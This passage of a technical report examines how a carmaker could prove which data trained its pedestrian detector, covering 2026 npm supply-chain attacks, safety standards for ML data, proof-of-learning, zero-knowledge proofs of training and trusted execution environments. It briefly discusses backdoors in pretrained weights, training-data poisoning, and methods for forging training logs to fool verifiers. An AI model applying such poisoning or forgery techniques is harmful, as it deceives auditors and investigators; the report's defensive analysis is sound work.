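3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read the login token from the computer's memory. It used the token to obtain a Fulcio certificate, sign attestations and publish the packages.

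The attestations listed the right project, workflow and branch. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral.

Several reports described the attestations as Build 3. The SLSA project says that npm's system reaches only Build 2, and that Build 3 does not allow one build to plant files in another's cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but the rule is explicit and the attack plainly broke it. Users couldn't tell the level just by verifying an attestation, because they also had to know how well the build service isolated its jobs.

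Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because the project's own tests had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. Monitoring could have helped, since an alert for any release from a failed run would have gone off within minutes. By July, GitHub had made the shared cache read-only for jobs that untrusted outsiders can trigger, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

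Better isolation wouldn't have stopped the next attack. On 1 June, someone using a Red Hat employee's GitHub account published malicious versions of at least 32 packages. Unit 42, a security research group, says the packages together had about 80,000 downloads a week. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), an early analysis, found that the attacker had put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, most of which probably existed for only seconds. Red Hat's main branch required a review of every change, so the attacker avoided it.

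npm accepted the packages because it checked the project and the workflow's file name but not the branch. Project owners can add a branch restriction, and BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat hadn't. The attestation for one package recorded that the build came from a branch called "oidc-61fff775", which is an odd place to find an official release. Anyone who had compared the branch with the expected one could have rejected the package. A policy that also demanded Source 4 records would have done so too, since nobody had reviewed the code.

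*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm had tied publishing permissions to a project's name rather than its permanent number, so anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish the packages linked to it. npm now cancels permissions that nobody has validated within 48 hours.

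### Registries in late 2026

By the end of October 2026, the largest registries could store attestations, but installing a package rarely involved checking one. The table combines Nesbitt's survey of registries with tests of their installation tools from *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026).

| Registry | Attestations since | When they are automatic | Signature checks at installation |
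|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | April 2023 | With trusted publishing, since July 2025; builds on GitHub or GitLab only | Only with extra configuration |
| PyPI (Python) | November 2024 | With trusted publishing and the standard GitHub upload tool | Missing or incomplete in pip, the standard installer |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | November 2024 | For GitHub builds, in the 4.1 series | Only with extra configuration |

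npm's build record identifies the source version and workflow, but PyPI's default attestation shows only which trusted publisher uploaded the file. This gives the carmaker less to check for Python packages, and most machine learning software is written in Python.

Ryan tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install packages, on a simulated network where the registry had become malicious. Only Go's verified signatures by default. Six others could do so with extra configuration, nine had missing or incomplete verification, and nine had no signatures to verify.

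Hash checking was somewhat more common. Many projects keep a lockfile, a list of the exact package versions they use, often with their hashes. Two package managers checked the hash of every package even without a lockfile, and nine more did so when one was present. A lockfile would protect the carmaker if a registry later swapped a file, but not if the package was already malicious when an engineer first added it.

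In the debate that InfoQ summarises, some programmers want authors to sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. One critic described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let the buyer reset the password and gain access to roughly 70,000 companies. Others replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish and updates take time, and that a compromised build system will sign malware anyway.

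The attacks of 2026 mostly support the second view, at least where the build can access the signing key. An author's key on a separate device might have stopped the TanStack releases. npm's staged publishing has much the same effect without requiring authors to manage keys. It holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step. BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but maintainers have to turn it on.

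The carmaker probably downloads packages once to an internal server and installs them on its training computers from there. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that a registry's protections don't automatically extend to such copies, or to transfers onto machines with no internet connection. The carmaker should therefore copy the attestations along with the packages, and record each package's digest and expected identity in the detector's baseline. Its software can then reject any package whose project, workflow or branch doesn't match the baseline.

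It would also make sense to wait a few days before adopting a new release. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing one, which gives researchers time to find malware. The delay does almost no harm if the training framework already works, but when a patch closes a hole attackers are already using, the carmaker would have to shorten the wait and do its own check of the new code.

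## What safety standards for machine learning ask of data (from 2020)

A carmaker will probably sign its manifests, log every change to its images and check its software packages only if a customer, a regulator or a safety standard expects it. Under DO-178C and ISO 26262, engineers have to infer that training images and labels belong in the baseline. Four newer documents cover data for machine learning directly. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to road vehicles, while guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the draft industry standard ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe, apply to aviation.

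None of the four documents is a law. In a standard, "shall" marks what a company must do to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. EASA uses "should" for its objectives because they are guidance, but it can apply them to individual certification projects. The data requirements mostly name a property, such as a known origin or protection from corruption, and engineers decide whether a checksum, a hash or a signature is good enough.

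### UL 4600

UL, a US safety organisation, published the UL 4600 standard in April 2020 for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its main author was Philip Koopman, who also worked on the checksum study for the FAA. A second edition followed in 2022, and a third in 2023 added material on driverless trucks. UL 4600 wouldn't cover the carmaker's detector, which helps a human driver, but it would cover the same detector in a driverless taxi.

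The standard sets out what a safety case has to discuss, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum miss rate. Each clause lists topics for the developer to address, called prompts, which come in four grades. A developer must always address mandatory prompts and may leave out a required one only if it doesn't fit the product. Highly recommended prompts are good practice, and a developer needs a reason to skip one. Recommended prompts are suggestions. An independent assessor judges whether the safety case addresses the prompts properly.

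UL 4600's machine learning prompts cover whether the training and test data suit the intended use. Another clause covers tools, including software that is never installed in the car, such as the program annotators use to draw boxes. If an update to that program shifted every saved box ten pixels to the left, the carmaker's manifest would accurately record the shifted boxes, and the detector would learn from them. The clause requires the carmaker to identify tools that could affect safety and explain how it limits the risk. It also covers components bought from other companies.

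UL 4600's clause on the product's life cycle covers the supply chain, manufacturing and updates in the field. The carmaker has to argue that the taxis on the road still match the ones in the safety case. A digest of the weights would be good evidence for this, but UL 4600 doesn't require one. It requires a security plan and leaves most of the technical detail to security standards, so it doesn't go out of date whenever cryptographers break an algorithm. This flexibility also leaves a lot to the assessor, who might accept a matching CRC as proof that nobody had replaced the file, even though an attacker can easily make a different file with the same CRC.

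### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO released ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to ISO's summary of its scope, the document applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles, so it covers the detector whether or not the car has a driver. ISO charges for the text, but *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements and applies them to a system that recognises road signs. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group responsible for the document.

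Clause 11 is about data. ISO's table of contents divides the life of a dataset into safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In Hawkins's list, a company that claims to conform must do the following:

- Define a life cycle for its datasets, from gathering the data to maintaining it, and allow for changes when the safety requirements change or the system shows weaknesses on the road.
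- Identify the properties of the data that matter for safety.
- Analyse the datasets for insufficiencies that could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and look for their root causes.
- Write dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures.
- Keep the dataset requirements traceable to the safety requirements for the AI system.

This work produces a description of the life cycle, evidence from each of its phases, evidence from the safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements. Much of the rest is advice, and all eight annexes are informative, so a company can conform without following them. According to ISO's introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on processes or products, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument.

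The umbrella problem illustrates this process. The carmaker might have a safety requirement that the detector miss no more than 2% of pedestrians, whatever they are carrying. The safety analysis finds that the training images contain very few umbrellas. The engineers write a dataset requirement for at least 20,000 pictures of people with umbrellas, a quarter of them taken at night. They link it to the 2% requirement, and someone counts the new images when they arrive.

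An auditor can follow that link from the safety requirement to the count. But in clause 11, traceability means a connection between written requirements. The auditor wouldn't learn from it which camera took a particular picture, or whether the engineers made the count on the dataset they later used for training. The carmaker can fix the second problem by recording the manifest's digest beside the count.

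### The road sign example

Hawkins's system must detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames where one is within 80 metres of the car, and locate them within 1.2 metres of their true position. The engineers turn these requirements into one target for the neural network: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the network misses signs, raises false alarms or misplaces the boxes it draws around signs.

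The network has to reach this score in varied conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. One of the dataset requirements is to have samples of every viable combination. If all of them were viable, there would be

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The dataset has about 52,000 images and 43 kinds of sign. Covering each sign in each combination once would take 74,304 images, so a team could not fully meet the requirement with the original photographs, even before setting some aside for testing. In the example, the engineers find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. They check a random sample of the AI-generated images.

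Synthetic images have more complicated origins. A rainy picture, for example, comes from a real photograph, a generator and its settings, and a fault in the generator could affect thousands of images. For each image, the carmaker should record the digest of the original photograph and the version of the generator, so that it can find and remove affected images later.

The photographs in the example come from German roads, although the car is meant for the UK. The engineers remove signs that don't exist in the UK and confirm that the images have the same resolution as those from the car's own camera. The other requirements cover how boxes are drawn and the balance between kinds of sign. All five requirements concern whether the data is suitable, so checking them would not reveal that someone had later replaced a thousand images.

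The example handles testing better than the older rules. The engineers train many candidate networks and choose among them with internal test data. They then test the chosen network on a separate verification dataset, made by people who had no part in the development. This avoids the inflated score a detector gets when it is tested on the same images used to choose it.

The engineers save time by starting from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and they record such choices and the reasons for them in a development log. None of the five requirements covers the images used to train the truck's network. If an attacker had put a backdoor in those weights, it might survive the new training. The log should at least contain the digest of the truck's weights file, so that the carmaker can tell whether it is affected if the truck's developer later reports a problem.

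### EASA's objective DM-01

EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, from December 2021, covers systems that assist people and is more specific about the history of each piece of data. Under objective DM-01, developers should write data quality requirements for determining where the data came from, tracing it through every step until the system uses it, and having mechanisms to prevent corruption during storage and processing. The other requirements concern labelling, accuracy, resolution, completeness and the independence of the training and test data.

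EASA moved this list to objective DA-04 in Issue 02 of the paper, published in March 2024, and added corruption during transmission over a network. Issue 02 also covers systems that work in a team with people. DM-01 now covers identifying data sources and collecting suitable data, so an engineer who writes "complies with DM-01" in a safety case has to say which issue of the paper they mean.

For each objective, EASA may give an "anticipated means of compliance", a suggested way to meet it. For the data quality requirements, the suggestion starts from ED-76A, the standard for aeronautical databases of runways and beacons. A training image goes through more steps than a runway coordinate. The carmaker's camera takes the picture, a program blurs number plates, an annotator draws boxes and another program shrinks the image from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000. To trace the image, the carmaker needs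 a record of every step, preferably with digests of the input and output. If the blurring program turns out to be faulty, the engineers can then find every training image that went through it.

The digests wouldn't show whether a step had damaged the data. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall in the original picture would be 10 pixels tall after shrinking, and perhaps unrecognisable. EASA asks for a mechanism to ensure that the data still meets its quality requirements after each transformation, which would mean checking the small pedestrians again.

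When data comes from outside, EASA lets developers treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin, provided they clarify how the supplier managed the data up to that point. This is realistic, because few customers can trace a commercial dataset back to every photographer. However, an attacker who bought an expired web domain would poison the images before the supplier collected them, so the quality of the supplier's records matters a great deal.

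### Independence between training and test images

Issue 02 requires strict separation of training and test data for more critical systems, but says that some overlap in images might be acceptable for less critical ones. If 5,000 of the carmaker's 50,000 test images were also in the training set, and the detector found every pedestrian in those, a true miss rate of 2% would be measured as about 1.8%.

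A program can check part of this in seconds by comparing the manifests of the two sets and listing every digest that appears in both. It would miss near-identical consecutive frames, because their digests are entirely different. The carmaker should also keep all the frames from one drive in the same set, which requires a record of where each image came from.

Issue 02 also suggests measuring performance for all pairs of operating conditions rather than every combination. Hawkins's example has 183 pairs of values, such as heavy rain with a dark street, and each test image covers 15 of them. Covering these pairs is far more achievable than covering all 1,728 combinations, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a damaged sign are all present.

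### Configuration management

Objective CM-01 extends DO-178C-style configuration management to machine learning. It lists reproducibility among the principles but does not specify whether retraining must produce identical weights.

EASA's suggested means of compliance with CM-01 lists the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen (final) model, and all the tools that transformed the data. A carmaker that followed it would no longer need to debate whether its raw images belonged in the baseline. However, the baseline could still omit the datasets behind discarded detectors, because the suggestion covers only data used for the frozen model.

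The paper doesn't say how to check whether two copies of a dataset are the same version. A file name such as "train_final_v3" would satisfy a lenient reading of CM-01. The engineers would be better off using the manifest's digest as the version number, because they have 2 million images that change every night and nobody has to remember to update a digest.

Under Issue 02, the developer verifies the trained model and the inference model, the version converted for the aircraft's hardware, separately, using the test data on both. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean running the 50,000 images through both the 100 MB file and the 25 MB one, then testing the converted model on the hardware it will run on. If a certified model moves to a new chip, EASA expects the developer to repeat much of the implementation work but not to collect new data.

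These tests link the two files by comparing their behaviour. The carmaker still needs a digest to show that the 25 MB file in a given car is the one it tested. EASA comes close to asking for this in its advice on development practice, where it recommends strict version control so that "only tested and approved models are deployed to production".

### Models bought from other companies

The requirements on data are much weaker for a ready-made model. Suppose the carmaker buys a pedestrian detector from a supplier that keeps its training images secret. Under Issue 02, the carmaker would apply the data quality requirements only to its own test images. It would have to check that the model suits its new use, deactivate functions it doesn't need, and pay particular attention to the versions of the model and its documentation. It could rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training process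 if they were good enough.

The buyer could therefore meet the data objectives without any record of the images used to train the model. A model with a backdoor would probably pass the buyer's tests, since the test images are unlikely to contain the pattern that triggers it. EASA's approach is understandable, as many suppliers wouldn't hand over their data, but it requires the least information about the data that buyers know least about.

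The carmaker could demand a signed attestation that identifies the training dataset by its digest. This wouldn't let the carmaker inspect the images, but if an investigator later gained access to them, the carmaker could compare the attestation with the evidence.

The rules are stricter if the carmaker trains the bought model further on its own images (transfer learning). The data quality objectives then apply to the new training, validation and test sets, while the original training images remain the supplier's concern.

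### EASA's proposed rules and what followed in 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the proposal is meant to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The relevant section of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems, among other things, to manage the origin of their data and to take appropriate measures against poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The EU has to take these duties into account when it writes aviation rules, but they don't apply to aircraft directly.

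The proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes regulatory staff at CAE, a flight training company, who describe the proposal's requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. Such rules are unlikely to name a hash function, so the choice will probably be left to industry standards or individual projects.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September 2026. EASA had also not yet published the second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to individual parts of aviation.

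EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. In reinforcement learning, much of the training data comes from the system's own attempts in a simulator. A manifest of images wouldn't describe that data, so a developer would also have to identify the simulator, its settings and its random seeds.

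In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) describes configuration control and controls on data collection, selection and labelling as parts of AI assurance. It suggests that regulators ask developers how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets. A developer could use signed manifests to answer the question about protection, although EASA doesn't ask for them.

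### ARP6983 / ED-324

A joint committee of SAE International, a US engineering body, and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019 and is drafting the industry standard that might supply the detail. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, as of August 2025. The first ballot had brought about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but warned that the dates could change.

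The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and models that don't change after training. For aircraft software, it goes no higher than level C, the third most critical level, so an aircraft maker couldn't use it for a network whose failure might be catastrophic.

The draft sets data quality requirements at the level of the whole system. It also introduces the machine learning constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Engineers treat this as a single unit, which would prevent a car from receiving new weights while keeping the old code for preparing images. A braking threshold on another controller might still fall outside the unit, so the carmaker would have to decide where to draw the boundary.

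The committee treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" presumably means that the model meets its agreed performance threshold, since any detector will sometimes miss people and the committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds. The practical advantage of this view is that the existing software standards, with their part numbers and load checks, can apply to the finished model.

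The draft leaves information security out of the first issue. The committee approved a subgroup on the subject only in July 2025, and a month later the subgroup was still writing its charter. The first issue would therefore give developers rules for managing data, but not for protecting it against deliberate alteration.

### Accidental and deliberate corruption

The other documents also treat attacks separately. ISO/PAS 8800's scope lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but not attacks, which carmakers normally handle under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. EASA covers deliberate poisoning of datasets in a section on the duties of organisations, apart from its data quality requirements. UL 4600 addresses attacks through its security plan.

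There are good reasons for this, since safety engineers and security engineers have different skills, and methods of attack change faster than a safety standard can. But both teams can miss the same threat. The safety team might protect each label file with a CRC-32, as the aviation industry has long done for its databases, and reasonably conclude that the data "will not be corrupted". The security team might concentrate on the car's wireless connections and never check the annotators' server. An intruder there could delete several hundred boxes and adjust the file until the CRC matched, without either team's review finding a problem.

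Using SHA-256 for both purposes would remove much of the problem with almost no extra work, provided the carmaker signed the digests or kept them where the intruder couldn't change them. The standards could help by stating whether "corruption" includes deliberate changes. Until they do, the carmaker should write its own requirement that covers deliberate changes.

The table compares the four documents. The last column gives techniques that would serve each property; the carmaker would be choosing them for itself.

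| Property | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA, Issue 02 | ARP6983 / ED-324, 2025 draft | Suitable technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Part of the argument that the data is suitable | Required life cycle covers gathering; Hawkins lists no separate rule on origin | Objective DA-04; a later stage may count as the origin for outside data | Data quality requirements; no detail in the committee's summary | Manifest signed by the supplier |
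| Traceability | Safety case links claims to evidence | Required between dataset requirements and safety requirements | DA-04, from origin to use through every step | No detail on data in the committee's summary | Signed record of each step, with digests |
| Protection from corruption | Developer's argument, plus a required security plan | Through the required safety analysis; scope does not list attacks | DA-04; deliberate poisoning covered separately | Information security outside the first issue | SHA-256 digests in a signed manifest |
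| Versioning | Prompts on changes and updates | Required management and maintenance of datasets, alongside ISO 26262 | CM-01; suggested means names datasets and data tools | Existing software standards for the finished model | Manifest digest as the version number |
| Same model tested and deployed | Safety case has to match the product | Required assessment of differences between the development and vehicle environments, and tests of the integrated system | Tests of both the trained and the converted model | Model and its data processing treated as one unit | Digest in the test report, checked against the file in the vehicle |

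## Evidence of which data trained a model (from 2021)

A carmaker that follows these standards will have a signed manifest for its dataset and a signed digest for its detector's weights. Neither signature shows that the dataset produced the weights. Suppose the engineers discover after training that annotators deleted the boxes around 500 pedestrians with umbrellas. They restore the boxes and sign a manifest of the corrected dataset, but they keep the old weights because retraining would take a week. After an accident, an investigator who checks both signatures will wrongly conclude that the detector learned from the corrected labels.

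The investigator can't tell from the model's 25 million weights which version of the labels produced them. The carmaker would have to supply other evidence, and it has four options: a training log that others can partly repeat, a mathematical proof, a signed record from the system that ran the training, or a statement signed by the processor.

### Repeating parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a company to show that it trained a model itself and did not steal it. During training, the company saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also logs the settings, which examples it used at each step, and hashes of those examples. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. The verifier does the following:

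1. Test whether the starting weights look like random numbers of the declared kind.
2. For each pass through the data, find the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Go back to the checkpoint before each of these changes and repeat the training steps with the logged examples.
4. Accept the log if the results are close enough to the next checkpoints.

The verifier can't demand an exact match because graphics processors add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and image order gave 0.955, so the copy was nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Forcing operations into a fixed order reduced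 this error only to 0.569 and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The verifier therefore has to check short segments instead of repeating the whole run.

The method is affordable for the pedestrian detector. If the carmaker trains on batches of 128 images and passes through the dataset 50 times, it takes

50 × 2,000,000 / 128 = 781,250 steps.

Saving the 100 MB of weights every 1,000 steps would take up 78 GB. A verifier who repeated one segment per pass would run 50,000 steps, or 6.4% of the training. That would take about eleven hours if the original run took a week. The verifier would need similar hardware and the images for those segments. The carmaker could publish only the hashes at first and hand over the images on request.

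However, researchers soon found ways to forge a log for stolen weights. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed inventing evenly spaced checkpoints between made-up starting weights and the stolen ones. The forger then alters the training images so that repeating a segment barely changes the weights. Each invented step is smaller than the verifier's tolerance, so the log passes.

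Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this attack worked only if the forger could choose the interval between checkpoints, so the verifier could prevent it by demanding a shorter one. But they also devised attacks that worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation. One weakness was the rule of checking the largest changes, because a forger who knows it can steer the verifier towards particular segments, for example by doing a little genuine training there. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without better understanding how neural networks learn.

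The investigator has a different problem, because the carmaker did train the detector but may be lying about which data it used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace examples in a genuine training log with others that produce almost identical changes to the weights. Proof-of-learning also assumes that a forger wants to spend less on computing than the original training cost, but a carmaker facing a lawsuit might be willing to spend more.

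### Checking the data as well as the work

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to detect false claims about training data even when the trainer has plenty of computing power. They kept the log and the repeated segments and added two techniques.

One is to derive the random seed from the dataset:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, ∘ means joining values end to end, and r is a number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the carmaker restored even one box after training, the new dataset would give a completely different order, which wouldn't match the checkpoints. The carmaker also can't design images that push the weights in a chosen direction, because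 it doesn't know what the weights will be when each image comes up.

The other technique tests whether the model has recently seen an example. Models make smaller errors on data they have just trained on, so Choi and colleagues define a memorisation score for an example d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d.

If the error averages 3.0 on held-out texts and is 2.8 on d, the score is 0.2. The score usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then fades. The verifier can check whether the scores of the examples logged for each segment jump at the right checkpoint, since they don't when the checkpoints are invented.

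Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on published models with up to a billion. They needed to test only 1% of the examples, which took 1.3% of the computing used for training, plus the computing needed to repeat any suspicious segments. The tests detected logs that combined two different runs and segments in which the trainer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data.

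Undeclared data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test examples it has never seen. When the researchers secretly added 5% of computer code to one training segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the deception. A trainer who added a modest amount of data to a few segments would go undetected, and the method can't detect a deliberately inserted backdoor.

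The method would probably catch the carmaker that swapped its manifest afterwards, because the order of the images would be wrong. It would probably miss one that had planned the deception, derived the seed from the corrected dataset and trained on the faulty labels. A segment of 1,000 steps uses 128,000 images, of which only about 32 would have missing boxes, and their effect on the weights would most likely be smaller than the tolerance for rounding. The experiments covered only language models, and Choi and colleagues expect the tests may need adjusting for image models that see the same data many times.

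A carmaker should adopt the seed rule in any case, since it requires only some hashing. The rest of the method needs a verifier whom the carmaker trusts with its images, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

Later researchers have tried to strengthen such logs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed scaling up proof-of-learning and making it robust against forgers as unsolved problems. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a compact sketch of the training state that takes little enough computation to produce at every update. A verifier then checks a random sample. The aim is to show that a trainer used the data it declared and did not use certain other data.

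Another approach is to pay several companies to run the same training and compare the results. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this works if one of the companies is honest and engineers have removed the variation caused by hardware. This approach at least doubles the cost of training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In a proof of training, the carmaker publishes commitments to its dataset and its weights, which are short values that fix the contents without disclosing them. The carmaker then proves that the declared training procedure turns the committed dataset into the committed weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that does this for deep networks. The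 verifier has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, not the carmaker, its staff or its hardware.

The prover first rewrites the training as arithmetic on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Most of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover uses it to combine the terms in pairs, leaving half as many. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A false total would pass only if the verifier happened to send a random number that hid the error, which is extremely unlikely with about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers.

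For operations that aren't sums or products, such as exponentials, both sides agree on a table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The proof has to cover the network's predictions, the calculation of the adjustments and the update of the weights at every training step.

This takes a lot of computation and memory. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one step for a model with 7 billion weights required 2.9 TB of memory in total, so the software handled one layer at a time to fit the work on a single graphics processor.

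Researchers have applied proofs of training to the largest models by proving only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for the same technique, and a laptop could check the final proof for a whole run in under 0.2 seconds. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks the test texts, and the developer proves the score.

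| System | What the prover shows | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on a single example | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens (word fragments) | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
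| Liang and colleagues | A test score, not the training | 1.1 to 13 billion weights | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |

A proof of the test score could be useful in a safety case, but it wouldn't help the investigator, because it doesn't depend on which data trained the model.

At Kaizen's speed, the detector's 781,250 steps would take about 22 years to prove. A hundred machines working in parallel might finish in twelve weeks, but the training run itself took one week. Faster methods exist for some networks, but Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work needed for any proof that follows the whole training process grows in proportion to the number of steps. It is more realistic to prove how a bought model was fine-tuned over a few hundred steps.

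If the cost came down, an auditor could also ask questions about the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that its committed dataset produced its committed weights, and auditors can later request further calculations over both. For example, an auditor might ask the carmaker how many boxes carry the label "umbrella" and get a provably correct answer without seeing any images.

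Current systems convert the model to whole numbers, so a carmaker that trained in the usual 32-bit format would be proving a slightly different calculation. A commitment also differs from the SHA-256 digest in the signed manifest, so the carmaker would have to show that both cover the same images. Liao and colleagues' commitments rely on an elliptic curve, the kind of mathematics that came into doubt in December 2026. A dishonest prover who could break the curve could change the data behind a commitment. Xia and colleagues describe hash-based alternatives that don't use elliptic curves.

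### Training as a build

The training system can instead sign a record of what it did, which takes less computation. In 2023 Google proposed treating training as a build under SLSA, a framework that grades software build services. The dataset and any pretrained model are then dependencies, like the libraries in an ordinary program, and the weights are the output.

Google argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning but did need better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. For training that didn't require graphics processors or similar chips, Google suggested using existing build services such as GitHub Actions. Its own experimental tools were for smaller models.

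SLSA's levels are a poor fit for training on large GPU clusters. Build 3 requires each build to be isolated, which an ordinary build service can do by starting a fresh virtual machine, running a fixed script for a few minutes and deleting the machine. A large language model, however, may train for months on thousands of GPUs. Chips fail, and engineers restart the run from a checkpoint, often after changing the settings or removing bad data. The checkpoints sit on shared storage, where another job might be able to alter them, much as attackers altered the shared caches of build services in 2026. A record that lists only the original inputs would not show the restarts, the changes to settings and data, or any tampering with checkpoints.

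The company also tends to own the cluster, so the administrators who could tamper with the training may control the signing key too. Repeating the run cannot reveal tampering, because the second set of weights would differ from the first even if no one had tampered.

The pedestrian detector is small enough to avoid most of these problems. The carmaker could reserve a few GPU servers for each run, erase them beforehand and keep the signing key on a separate machine. If it had to restart the run, it could treat each stretch between restarts as a separate build and include the previous checkpoint's digest among the inputs. The signed records would add almost nothing to the cost of training. The investigator would still have to trust whoever ran the servers.

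### Statements signed by the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to reduce the need for that trust. It is an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or change. The carmaker could use one as follows.

1. The processor hashes the software it loads into the TEE, including the training program.
2. The training program hashes the dataset as it reads it, and trains the detector.
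3. The program hashes the final weights and creates a record with both digests.
4. The TEE signs the record, together with the hash of the software, using a key that the processor's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the software's hash with that of a program it has examined.

The last step matters because the TEE shows only which program ran. A badly written program might hash the corrected labels in one folder and train on the faulty labels in another, and the TEE would still sign the result. Someone has to read the code to rule this out.

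In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe a prototype they built at Intel Labs that creates such records at every stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model.

- An attestation client runs beside the training program. One part follows the job through Kubeflow, a tool for managing machine learning work, and hashes every dataset, checkpoint and settings file that goes in or out. Another part obtains signed measurements from Intel TDX, the TEE in Intel's server processors.
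- A transparency log stores the records, along with digests of files known to be good. It is an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's log.
- A verification service checks signatures and digests first, then the TEE's measurements, and finally the model's history as far back as the user's policy requires.

Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from a deployed model back to the original data. Spoczynski and colleagues chose C2PA's manifest format but had to write about 2,300 lines of code because existing tools handled models poorly.

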